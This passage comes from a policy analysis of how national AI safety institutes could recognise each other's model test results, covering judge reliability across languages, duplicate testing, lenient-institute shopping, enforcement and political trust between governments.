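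In the Network's third exercise, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that those best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools. If a recognised protocol had included the same judges, every institute's results would have contained the same errors.

Each year, the arrangement could require a second test, by a different method, of some models chosen at random. These tests could be more frequent where the method is new. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly suggest duplicating the interpretation of results when methods are uncertain. Korea and Singapore have shown that two institutes can build separate tests for the same risk. The second tests would use part of the savings from recognition, but without them, agreement between institutes could become misleading.

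### Recognition may lower standards to those of the weakest member

If members had to treat all results as equally good, a developer could take its model to the least demanding institute and present the result everywhere. Narrow claims reduce this danger because they don't treat institutes as equal. If a weaker institute with a shortfall of 10 points and an expanded uncertainty of 20 reports 35%, the true score could be as high as 65%, so the result can't show that the model is below 60%. The same score from institute A would have an upper end of about 50%, which would be enough to show that.

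This protection works only if members enforce the rules against each other. In metrology, the institutes whose thermometer results deviated kept their published claims after a long investigation by their peers. AI institutes would have diplomatic reasons to be lenient too, so suspension after a second failure should not need a vote. The register should also show at least the other members every test that an institute begins on a model, so that a developer can't hide an unfavourable result. Members could still weaken the system together by agreeing on easy reference tests, and outsiders could detect this only from the published deviations and uncertainties.

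### Political trust may fail

In October 2026, the Trump administration dropped a request that American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not share unreleased models with the British institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is right, the US government had been able to discourage tests that the British results depended on, regardless of the British team's skill and even though both governments belonged to the Network.

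An arrangement between institutes can't prevent this. At best, it can keep working in part when relations are bad. Comparisons on downloaded models could continue, and existing claims would remain valid until they expired, but the supply of results on unreleased models could stop suddenly. A government that relied on those results would need enough staff and access of its own to resume testing.

Membership also involves a trade-off between speed and legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a group of like-minded countries as quick and expert but low in legitimacy, and well suited to standards for testing and measurement. A group that included China would have more legitimacy but move more slowly, and would suit standards on matters such as incident response. A small group is therefore probably the right place to start recognising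 scores.

Rivals could still exchange warnings. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that countries might share warnings even with China if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A warning about an open model requires little trust, because the receiving institute can download the model and repeat the test that caused alarm. A rival's assurance that a model is safe would be harder to check, because the institute would have to look for everything the rival might have missed.
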